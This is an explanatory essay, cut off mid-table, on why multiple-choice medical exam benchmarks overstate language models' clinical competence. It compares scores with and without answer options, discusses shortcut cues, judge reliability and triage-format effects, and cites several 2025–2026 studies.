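# Why Multiple-Choice Medical Scores Overstate Clinical Competence, and How Oracle Diagnosis Tests Resemble Those Exams

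## What medical exam question sets are and what their scores are taken to show

A medical multiple-choice question set is a collection of exam-style questions, each with a fixed list of options and one answer marked correct. Researchers use these sets to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On the best-known set, the strongest models now score above the figure researchers quote for human experts. Models often do worse when they must name a diagnosis without options, decide what to ask and which tests to order, or plan a treatment. It is therefore unclear how well a high exam score reflects clinical competence, which here means the ability to gather information, reach a diagnosis, choose treatment and revise decisions for actual patients.

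### The four question sets

MedQA-USMLE (MedQA) is probably the most widely used of these sets. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam for a US medical licence. The questions come from real exams and mock tests freely available online, so a MedQA score is not a result in the licensing exam itself. To comply with copyright law, the researchers randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. They set aside 1,273 questions for testing. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and 2 asked for a bare fact.

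MedMCQA is much larger, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 words against about 117 in MedQA. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022, *MedMCQA*) gathered about 193,000 questions from mock tests and from two exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, through which Indian medical graduates compete for postgraduate training places. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so researchers usually report scores on a separate validation portion. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026, *From Small to Large*) used 1,000 of those validation questions when they ran fourteen models on all four sets in September 2026.

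*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is less like an exam. It uses medical research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. The statin abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, and the keyed answer is yes. The test set has 500 questions.

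MedBullets is the newest and smallest set. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, collected 308 questions that the study website Medbullets had linked to on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The questions imitate Steps 2 and 3 of the USMLE, which test clinical reasoning more than Step 1 does. They also proved harder than MedQA's. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 78.6% on MedQA and 66.2% on MedBullets when questions in both sets had four options.

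On all four question sets, a program extracts the option the model chose and compares it with the key, and the score is the percentage of matches. The program does not grade the model's reasoning. Random guessing gives 25% on a four-option set, and always answering "yes" gives 55.2% on PubMedQA.

| Question set | Questions tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal | Human pass mark | Human "expert" score | Best model score, September 2026 |
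|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 60% | 87% | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | none | 78% | 81.6% |
| MedBullets | 303 | none | none | 89.1% |

The three figures in the "expert" column describe quite different people. For MedQA, Inspect Evals' *MedQA*, a ready-made version of the test in a public software library, gives 87% as the 95th percentile of human scores. That is the score of a very strong exam candidate, not an average specialist. It also seems to describe exam candidates in general rather than people who answered these 1,273 questions, because the longer version of *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) lists the same 60% and 87% for a different collection of USMLE questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues declined to give a human score, reasoning that the best students earn almost full marks while weak ones fail.

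The 90% for MedMCQA is the average mark of "merit candidates", the top performers in the Indian exams. The 78% for PubMedQA comes from one medical degree candidate, who labelled the questions without seeing the papers' conclusions. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues called it a lower bound on human performance, since several annotators together would probably do better. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) lists all three figures in a row labelled "expert score", and Nananukul and Kejriwal use the same label. A model said to exceed "expert level" may therefore have scored higher than the average top candidate on MedMCQA, or only higher than one student on PubMedQA.

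### How scores have changed

In 2020 the best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. In 2022 Liévin and colleagues narrowly achieved the first passing score, 60.2%, with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and computer code. They gave it five worked examples, sampled 100 answers to each question and took a majority vote. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) then reported a score of 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. Later in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, both within a point of the 87% figure.

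By 2025 several general-purpose models had passed it. *Second Opinion Matters* (2025), which promotes its own system, lists OpenAI's o3 at 94.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 91.0%. In the September 2026 tests, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each answered 1,205 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 94.7%. The 95% confidence interval is 93.3% to 95.8%, so the results don't reliably distinguish these two from the next two models, both from DeepSeek. All fourteen models passed. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9%, well above the 2023 version of GPT-4.

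Scores from different years are only roughly comparable because they depend on the prompt. GPT-4's 86.1% came from a prompt with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an answer directly, it scored 78.6%, and step-by-step reasoning raised that to 82.6%. The 7.5-point gap between 78.6% and 86.1% is almost as large as the 8.2 points the best score has gained since 2023, but prompting cannot account for a climb from 60% to 95%.

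On MedMCQA, another older set, the best score rose from 59.7% for Codex to 73.7% for GPT-4 and 83.8% in 2026, but it is still six points below that of the Indian merit candidates. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* describes MedMCQA questions as more about knowledge and USMLE questions as more about problem-solving, so the remaining shortfall is on the set that looks simpler.

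Scores on PubMedQA have hardly changed. Codex scored 78.2% in 2022, the best 2023 score was between 81% and 82%, and the best in 2026 was 81.6%. *BioMedLM* (2024) lists a version of BioGPT, a biomedical model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 81.0%. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the task may have a built-in ceiling, because a single human rater scored 78%. That seems plausible, since deciding whether a mixed result deserves "yes" or "maybe" is partly a matter of judgement, and a model that reads an abstract well may still disagree with the two people who made the answer key. If so, the flat scores are weak evidence about whether models have stopped improving. They do mean that the claim of "expert level on medical benchmarks" is firm for MedQA, marginal for PubMedQA and false for MedMCQA, and Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret their results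 the same way.

### What an exam item supplies

In one MedQA example that Jin, Pan and colleagues print, a model must choose the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms from four options. A 27-year-old man comes to an urgent care clinic after three days of pain when urinating. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but on a recent trip to Cancún he had unprotected sex with someone else. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, no sores or rash, and no tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme they release, but it contains no blood and a culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis.

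The answer is chlamydia, and reaching it takes medical knowledge. White cells in the urine are a sign of inflammation. The negative culture makes an ordinary bladder infection less likely, and the unprotected sex raises the odds of a sexually transmitted one. Chlamydia fits because it does not grow in a routine urine culture. Syphilis more typically begins with a sore than with painful urination, and lupus and tuberculosis are unlikely to explain three days of pain in this man.

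But the item also gives the reader several things for free:

- **Selected findings.** The man mentions Cancún only because someone asked him about travel. Someone also chose to run the urine tests and wrote down the results. A short case like this, in which another person has already selected and ordered the relevant findings, is a vignette. It does contain a few distractions, such as the mother's arthritis.
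- **A stated question.** The reader knows that the task is to find the cause. In the clinic, a doctor might first need to decide whether to treat before the results arrive, or whether the girlfriend needs a test too.
- **Four options.** Gonorrhoea can cause the same symptoms, and a doctor would normally test for it alongside chlamydia. It is not on the list, so the reader never has to tell the two apart. Someone who can rule out only lupus and tuberculosis already has an even chance of being right, and models lose much of their accuracy when the options disappear.
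- **One certain answer.** The key settles the matter at once. A doctor has to act on a probable diagnosis and may learn only later, from another test or from the patient's recovery, whether it was correct.

A clinical encounter involves more steps than an exam question. It begins with a complaint, which may be vague. The clinician takes a history, choosing each question based on the last answer, and examines the patient. They then draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and order tests to tell those conditions apart. After interpreting the results, the clinician settles on a working diagnosis and agrees a treatment with the patient. Follow-up gives a chance to notice that the diagnosis or treatment was wrong.

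The chlamydia item tests two of these steps, interpreting results and choosing a diagnosis. Other MedQA items test choosing a treatment or the next test, and some also test knowledge of what causes a disease. In one, a 57-year-old man has weakness in an arm and a leg, and the reader has to recognise the nerve disease ALS and then pick the gene mutation that can cause it. That takes more reasoning than the chlamydia item, but the reader still makes one choice from a short list after reading a finished vignette. No item lets the reader question the patient or change a treatment that fails. The typical MedMCQA question is less like clinical work, because it tests a single fact. PubMedQA tests the reading of research, which is a skill a good doctor needs but not a step in seeing a patient.

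### The inference from score to competence

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures, so it depends on what they claim the score shows. A driving theory test has high construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but much lower validity as a measure of whether that person can drive.

The inference at issue is that a language model has clinical competence if it scores as well as expert doctors on medical exam questions. Companies come close to stating this in their announcements. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search service, announced that its system was the first AI to score over 90% on the USMLE, said the score surpassed "expert-level performance", and presented it as a sign of AI's potential to revolutionise healthcare.

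A high score on a medical licensing exam is weaker evidence of clinical competence in a language model than in a doctor. It is reasonable to take the score seriously, since the USMLE helps decide who may practise medicine. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which found GPT-4 more than 20 points above the pass mark, describes it as a programme "used to assess clinical competency and grant licensure". But doctors must do more than pass the exam. They also spend years working with patients under supervision, so a high score usually comes from someone who has practised the steps that the exam leaves out. A language model's score doesn't show that it can do those steps. The model may have reasoned through the case, but as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, it may instead have earned the same mark by recognising the answer among the options or remembering the question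 from its training data, a problem known as contamination.

Singhal and colleagues found early evidence that a model can do well on medical exam questions but answer the public's health questions poorly. Flan-PaLM held the record on MedQA when they asked clinicians to judge its longer answers to 140 questions of the kind that members of the public ask. The clinicians judged 61.9% of its answers to be in line with scientific consensus and 29.7% to be potentially harmful, compared with 92.9% and 5.7% for answers by other clinicians. After the researchers tuned the model on a small number of good examples, the new version, Med-PaLM, reached 92.6% and 5.9%. The study was small, with one clinician rating each answer, and it tested written advice rather than patient care.

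Many researchers reject the inference from exam scores to clinical competence but still find the exams useful. Chen and colleagues argue that board exam questions rely on textbook knowledge, which suits models that learn mainly from medical texts, whereas doctors want help with patients who do not match the textbook. PubMedQA's first author, Qiao Jin, calls multiple choice unrealistic because there are no answer options in real life. He would keep the exams as a screen, because he thinks a model that cannot pass MedQA should not go on to any clinical evaluation.

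The claim that exam scores overstate clinical competence is therefore an objection to inferring competence from the scores, not to the exam as a test of knowledge. A model that answers 95% of MedQA correctly very probably knows a great deal of medicine, unless it has memorised the questions. The objection could also apply to a test without answer options, such as the part of MedR-Bench (2025) in which a model receives every recorded examination finding and has to name the disease.

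## Choosing an answer compared with producing one

A candidate can get a multiple-choice question right by recall, recognition, elimination or guessing. In the chlamydia question, a candidate who covers up the options and still names chlamydia has recalled the answer. One who first suspects an ordinary bladder infection, then sees chlamydia on the list and realises that it explains the negative culture, has recognised it. A candidate who knows little about chlamydia can still find the answer by eliminating lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. One who guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.

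All four methods earn the same mark, but some are more useful than others with patients. Recognition is of some use in practice, since a doctor who cannot recall a disease may still recognize it in a reference book or when a colleague mentions it. Eliminating options on an exam is less useful because it depends on the examiner having listed the right answer with only three wrong ones. It may not even require medical knowledge, since models have outscored physicians on questions about a fictional organ.

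### What guessing can explain

A standard correction estimates how much of a score comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. It gets every question it knows and a quarter of the others, so

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

and therefore

*k* = (4 × score − 1)/3.

The twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison averaged 82.3% across MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets with the options shown. Putting 0.823 into the formula gives a *k* of 0.764. By this estimate, the models knew about 76% of the answers, and blind guessing added only about 6 points.

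Guessing raised scores much more when models were weak. The best MedQA score of 2020, 36.7%, corresponds to a *k* of about 16%, so more than half of that score could have been luck. Guessing adds less than 2 points to the best score in September 2026, 94.7%.

Language models do not usually choose at random. A model that does not know the answer may favour one letter, but it will still score about 25% if each letter is correct equally often. A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats knowledge as all or nothing. If a candidate improves their odds by discarding two options, the formula counts part of that gain as knowledge. It also counts every recognised answer as known. The 76% therefore estimates how often the models did better than luck, and it may be well above the share of answers they could have produced unaided.

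### What happens without the options

To measure what the models could produce unaided, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from the same 2,576 questions and had each model answer in its own words. They left out PubMedQA, where the model faces the same three-way choice in either format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 served as the model judge, deciding whether each free-text answer matched the reference answer.

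Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 30.1 to 32.6). Every model lost at least 23 points. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, falling from 89.8% to 65.9%. Google's two medical models lost the most. MedGemma 4B fell 40.0 points to 38.8%, and MedGemma 27B fell 37.6 points to 48.5%.

Guessing cannot account for a drop of this size. Without options, the models failed 49.1% of the questions. If they had guessed blindly on those, the options would have raised their average to about 63%, well below their actual 82.3%. With the options, they must have answered at least 64% of the failed questions correctly. Ruling out two options and guessing between the other two would give only 50%. The models therefore often recognised the answer or eliminated nearly all the alternatives. The options can also reveal a lot about the question, since the strongest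 models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options alone.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop in *ROUNDS*, which tested seven models on 1,035 cases that all asked for a diagnosis. The models received each case over several conversation turns, in a fixed order, with the question at the end. Average accuracy fell 19.9 points, from 76.9% with answer options to 57.0% without. All seven models did worse without options on each of the five source datasets.

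The drop was largest, from 79.7% to 44.3%, on 100 publicly available skin cases from CRAFT-MD, a test built around simulated consultations. On another set of 99 skin cases, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini diagnosed every case correctly with answer options, but only 84.8% of them without.

Three of the datasets in *ROUNDS* draw on the same question sets that Nananukul and Kejriwal used:

| Question set | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with options | Without | Drop | Fang and colleagues: with options | Without | Drop |
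|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |

The two studies tested mostly different models, so comparing the rows cannot show why their results differ. The drops differ sharply on MedMCQA, where Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from across the medical curriculum and Fang and colleagues used only 174 that ask for a diagnosis. Much of the larger drop probably comes from questions that make little sense without their options.

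Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told a model, after it had given its diagnosis, that clinicians favoured a particular wrong one, and asked it to reconsider. In another version, they named both the right diagnosis and the wrong one, without saying how many clinicians supported each. Naming both instead of only the wrong one raised GPT-5-mini's final accuracy from 59.4% to 82.9%, and that of Med42-8B, a small medical model, from 9.8% to 66.1%. Part of the gain only undoes the harm of the misleading opinion, but the researchers think it is plausible that the models found it easier to recognise the right diagnosis than to produce it.

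Answer options help some models more than others, so removing them changes the rankings. In tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, MedGemma 27B scored 86.1% with options and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 77.4%, but without options MedGemma trailed slightly, at 48.5% to 49.9%. Developers' larger models led their smaller ones by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. The gap was smaller with options partly because the larger models had little room left to improve.

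*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in rankings among thirteen older models tested on 3,562 published case reports. Meditron-70B, a medical model, ranked third in multiple choice and tenth in free text. The study scored free-text answers by their similarity to the reference diagnosis, so those scores do not show how many diagnoses were correct.

The evidence that medical training makes models rely more on the options is weak. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest this because the two MedGemma models lost the most, but on MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B's drop was exactly average. In *ROUNDS*, MedGemma 27B lost less than GPT-OSS 20B on all five datasets. On MedQA, for example, it lost 11.1 points and GPT-OSS 20B lost 27.5.

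Answer length may also have affected the result. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per question in the multiple-choice test, counting both the prompt and the answer, but only about 180 in the open-ended one. Token use fell about as sharply for MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the largest and third-largest drops in score. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell less, from about 1,600 to about 490. Shorter prompts explain some of the decrease, but the three models whose scores dropped most probably also reasoned less before answering. It is unclear how much this lowered their scores. Turning off Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning mode lowered its multiple-choice score by only about 3 points, but reasoning may matter more when a model has to produce the answer itself.

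### Harder versions of the Polish exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered the questions in several ways besides removing the options. They collected 38,431 questions, each with five options, from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Some of the questions also came in an official English version. The researchers could alter 68% of the questions, and they tested 21 models on them. Each altered question received one of four changes:

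- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1, 3 and 4". In the altered version, the model had to say which statements were true.
- Some include an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers removed it and asked for every correct option.
- In others, "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option, so the model had to reject all the remaining ones.
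- Where a question made sense on its own, the researchers removed the options altogether.

The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. The researchers report that its score fell by 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish.

These figures average the first three kinds of alteration and leave out the open-ended questions, so they measure something different from the 31.3 points that Nananukul and Kejriwal found, even though the numbers are very close. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, compared with 75.1% on the complete original exams. That 12-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of removing options, because the open-ended questions include only some of the exam questions.

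The other alterations remove clues, but they also make the task harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right only 59% of the time. In the original version, it could recover from a mistake because the wrong combination might not appear among the options. A lower score on the altered version therefore doesn't measure only how much the original overstated the model's knowledge.

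Replacing the right answer with "None of the answers is correct" can also raise the score of a model that tends to choose that option. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals, and the researchers traced the gain to this tendency. The study is strong evidence that scores depend on question format, but weaker evidence about how much models depend on having options.

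### Questions that need their options

One objection to all these experiments is that some exam questions have no single answer without the options. One MedMCQA question reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about that tooth are true, and nothing in the question indicates which one the examiner had in mind. Another asks, "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The keyed answer is CRISPR, so a model that answered TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would not match the key.

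Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report screening out questions that are unanswerable without options, so the objection is a serious one for their 31.3-point drop. Lasik and colleagues used a program to screen theirs for suitable wording. Even so, when medical experts reviewed a sample of 1,200 open-ended questions and answers, they set aside 167 (14%) because the question was poor or outdated. If 14% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions were unanswerable without options, and the models missed every one, that would explain at most 14 points of the drop. The share could be higher, since they report no comparable screening.

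The objection applies much less to *ROUNDS*, because "What is the diagnosis?" makes sense without a list of options. A drop of about 20 points is therefore the safer estimate of how much answer options add to scores when the task is to name a disease. The estimate is still inexact, because the instructions and scoring method also differed between the two formats.

Another objection is that model judges might reject correct answers, making the open-ended scores too low. Each study asked people to check its judge, and their findings mostly point the other way:

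- Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian to review 50 verdicts, half of them acceptances and half rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other one borderline. That one was an acceptance: the model had named DNA damage in general, while the key specified breaks in both strands. With no mistakes among 25 rejections, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, but correcting for that would add less than 6 points to the average of 50.9%.
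- Fang and colleagues asked two resident physicians, who are doctors in specialist training, to review 70 diagnoses. The judge had matched each diagnosis to one of the original options without seeing the key. The physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, and it rarely missed a valid one.
- Lasik and colleagues recruited six medical experts and discarded the ratings of one who was out of line with the rest. In the 743 remaining ratings, the experts accepted 220 answers and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 among the experts but only 0.65 between the experts and the judge.

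So two of the three judges were too generous, which suggests that the true open-ended scores are lower and the gap is wider. The physicians' figure can't be used to correct the 57.0% in *ROUNDS*, because a program had already scored the more straightforward answers without the judge.

These checks mainly tested whether an answer matched the key, and were less informative about whether an unmatched answer was medically reasonable. Fang and colleagues counted any unmatched diagnosis as wrong, even if a doctor might have accepted it. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements for Lasik and colleagues. Some involved a valid reading of the question that the examiners had not intended. Others involved mistakes that the judge had overlooked, such as invented medical terms or errors in unnecessary detail.

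The objection that some questions need their options therefore weakens the larger estimate considerably. The objection about judges does not weaken either estimate much. Even without options, the models received a finished vignette, so the open-ended scores measure only part of unaided diagnosis, although they come closer to it than the multiple-choice scores do.

### Cueing in human exams

People also do better when they can see the options, an effect medical educators call cueing. Newble, Baxter and Elmslie (1979) found this effect when they compared multiple-choice and free-response tests of clinical competence. Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and Donkers (1996) distinguished positive cueing, where the list prompts an answer the candidate could not have produced, from negative cueing, where a tempting wrong option draws the candidate away from the right answer they would otherwise have given.

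The drop in models' scores does not show that they are worse than doctors at producing answers, because neither Nananukul and Kejriwal nor Fang and colleagues gave their open-ended questions to doctors. The 87% "expert" figure for MedQA describes people who could see the options. Comparing it with the models' 59.3% without options would be unfair, since a strong candidate would probably lose marks without them too. It is equally wrong to call a model an expert at diagnosis because it beat 87% with the options in view.

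### When a forced choice lowers the score

Giving a model answer options does not always help it. The clearest example comes from triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions. The service had to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department.

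In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose a level that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers acknowledged that a single-letter answer could not capture the more hedged advice the service might give in an ordinary conversation.

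In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued that the evaluation format caused much of the triage failure. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested general-purpose models. They gave each of five models an asthma emergency 50 times, requiring a letter answer in 25 runs and allowing free text in the other 25. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of its letter answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

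A larger experiment by the same group, on the original 60 vignettes, gave a different picture. This time the researchers varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately, and tested six models:

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
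| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Requiring a letter answer helped here, especially when the case was written like a patient's message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation improves triage performance.

The free-text answers to the emergencies were better than the 50.0% suggests. Whenever a judge scored one as not urgent enough, it had assigned level C, never a lower level. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the patient could not take one. The two model judges had to reduce that plan to a single letter, and they often chose C. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the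 patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

A clinician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers and rated 20 as safe. On the contested cases, the clinician agreed with the answer key about the right level less than half the time. The review shows that some of the apparent errors were disagreements about the key, or the result of forcing detailed advice into one category. The sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, so it does not establish that the models' advice is safe.

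The triage results are consistent with the finding that options raise scores on medical exams. An exam question lists specific diseases or treatments, including the correct one, so the list can supply an answer the model would not have produced on its own. The four triage levels are the same for every patient, so listing them gives no clue about the case. But the triage results also show that a free-text test is not necessarily more accurate, because its score depends on how a judge interprets the answer.

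The effect also varies by model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller open models on the 60 vignettes, written in a patient's style. Answering in free text instead of by letter raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7%, but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell by 6.7 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

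For Gemma 3 4B, most of the problem came from which letter stood for which triage level. It tended to choose B, a visit within weeks, when the patient needed to be seen within 48 hours. When the researchers shuffled the letter assignments, its letter accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost the same as its free-text accuracy. Shuffling made little difference to the other two models.

The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models by training simple classifiers on the numerical activity inside each model as it processed text. The classifiers could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats when they used activity from the case description. Just before the answer, the signal was clearly weaker in Gemma 3 12B and had disappeared in Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the format matters more when a model selects its answer than when it reads the case, although the experiment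 does not prove that the weaker signal caused the errors.

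## Correct answers that do not depend on medical reasoning

A shortcut is a feature of a test item that can be used to predict the correct answer without the medical knowledge the item is meant to test. In a well-known example, an image model learned to treat a ruler in a skin photograph as a sign of melanoma, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. In a written exam, the correct option might be more detailed than the others or repeat a word from the question.

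Ruling out options can take medical knowledge. In the chlamydia question, a candidate might reject lupus because it rarely causes three days of painful urination. The candidate could also reject it correctly through a shortcut, by noticing that the other three options are all bacteria.

These two candidates get the same score. Researchers try to separate them by perturbation, which means changing an item so that medical reasoning and the shortcut lead to different answers. Suppose they replace the correct answer, "*Chlamydia trachomatis*", with "none of the other answers". A model that has worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, while a model that matches unprotected sex to a sexually transmitted infection will choose syphilis.

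Researchers can also hide information needed to reason out the answer, such as the question itself or an X-ray. A model that depends on medical reasoning should then score no better than chance. If it scores higher, it has either used a clue in what remains or memorised the item.

### Questions about an organ that does not exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on questions about the Glianorex, an organ made up by the researchers. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote questions from its passages. Together they produced 488 questions with four options each, which they also translated into French.

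The models averaged 63.8% on the test without seeing the textbooks. GPT-4o scored highest, at about 73% in English. Two physicians, who had both taken at least one step of the USMLE in the previous five years, each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%, roughly what guessing would give. They said they had guessed because the questions relied on invented terms and often tested plain recall.

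One question describes a 45-year-old man in hospital with mood swings and tremors. He works night shifts, takes little exercise, eats processed food and drinks alcohol, and his family has a history of "Emotional Intensity Disease". The reader must choose a set of tests and treatments. Two options involve surgery or a transplant, and a third offers a special diet and no alcohol. The answer marked correct combines a supplement, an exercise plan, no alcohol, a better sleep schedule and stress management. A reader who has never heard of the disease can see that this option deals with almost every problem in the description.

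Matching treatments to a patient's habits takes some general medical sense as well as exam technique, so the 63.8% does not come entirely from shortcuts in the strict sense. To test how well a model could do from the options alone, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the four options without the question. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.1% when it could also read the question. Guessing would give 25%, so the options alone accounted for nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

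The researchers also read some of DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. It included invented facts about the organ, such as which scan was best for one of its diseases, and the assumption that these diseases behave like real autoimmune ones. The model also used exam technique, reasoning that a highly specific answer is often correct when the other choices are generic. These explanations may not show how the model reached its answers, because asking for them raised its score by only 0.2 points.

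The main doubt about the study is that language models wrote the questions. A model takes the right answer from the textbook but has to make up three wrong ones, which may leave clues to the right answer that other language models are unusually good at detecting. The researchers found no sign that DeepSeek-V3 chose options for their length, the most obvious clue to check. Models also did about equally well whichever model had written the questions, averaging 67% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and 64% on Claude's. GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly lower on its own English questions than on Claude's, so it was probably not recognising its own style. But the two models that wrote the questions may share habits that human examiners lack, in which case a real exam may contain fewer of these clues than the Glianorex questions did.

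The physicians' scores cannot resolve this doubt. Each physician answered only 100 questions, so a score of 27% is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 36%, and two people who resorted to guessing may not represent candidates who look for clues. The study shows that models can score far above chance on multiple-choice questions about a subject they know nothing about, but we can't infer from it how much of a MedQA score is obtained the same way, because a model that knows the answer doesn't need a shortcut.

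Griot and colleagues found that models that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions, and differences in one score accounted for about 60% of the variation in the other. They suggest that some of the progress on medical question sets may reflect better pattern recognition. That is possible, but more capable models do better on most tests, so the same correlation could appear even if MedQA measured medical knowledge well.

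### Real exam items with the question hidden

Options also give away answers in real exams. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B only the options, without the questions, from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. The models chose correctly about 40% of the time on MedQA and MedMCQA, and about half the time on MMLU. The MedQA result is notable because the hidden part is usually a long description of a patient.

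As a rough estimate from these figures, shortcuts add about 7 points more than blind guessing to an ordinary score. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, models failed 49.1% of the questions when they had no options. Blind guessing on those questions would have recovered about 12 points. If the options gave away the answer to 40% of them, the models would have recovered about 20 points. In total, the options added 31 points.

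The estimate assumes that options are as revealing on hard questions as on easy ones. It also counts every answer chosen without seeing the question as a shortcut, although some of those answers probably come from medical knowledge or memory of the original item. Even so, it suggests that shortcuts explain less than half of the benefit models get from seeing the options. Shortcuts should help the strongest models even less, because those models have fewer unsolved questions to use them on.

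### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of medical reasoning in large language models*, replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers" and found that models became less accurate. Cocchieri and colleagues made almost the same substitution on a larger scale, as one of seven versions of 3,154 questions. The other six versions left the questions unchanged, moved the correct answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options instead of the right one, or removed the options. For the version without options, a model judge compared each free-text answer with the original choices.

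| Model | Range of scores on the other six versions | "None of the provided options" | Correct on all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
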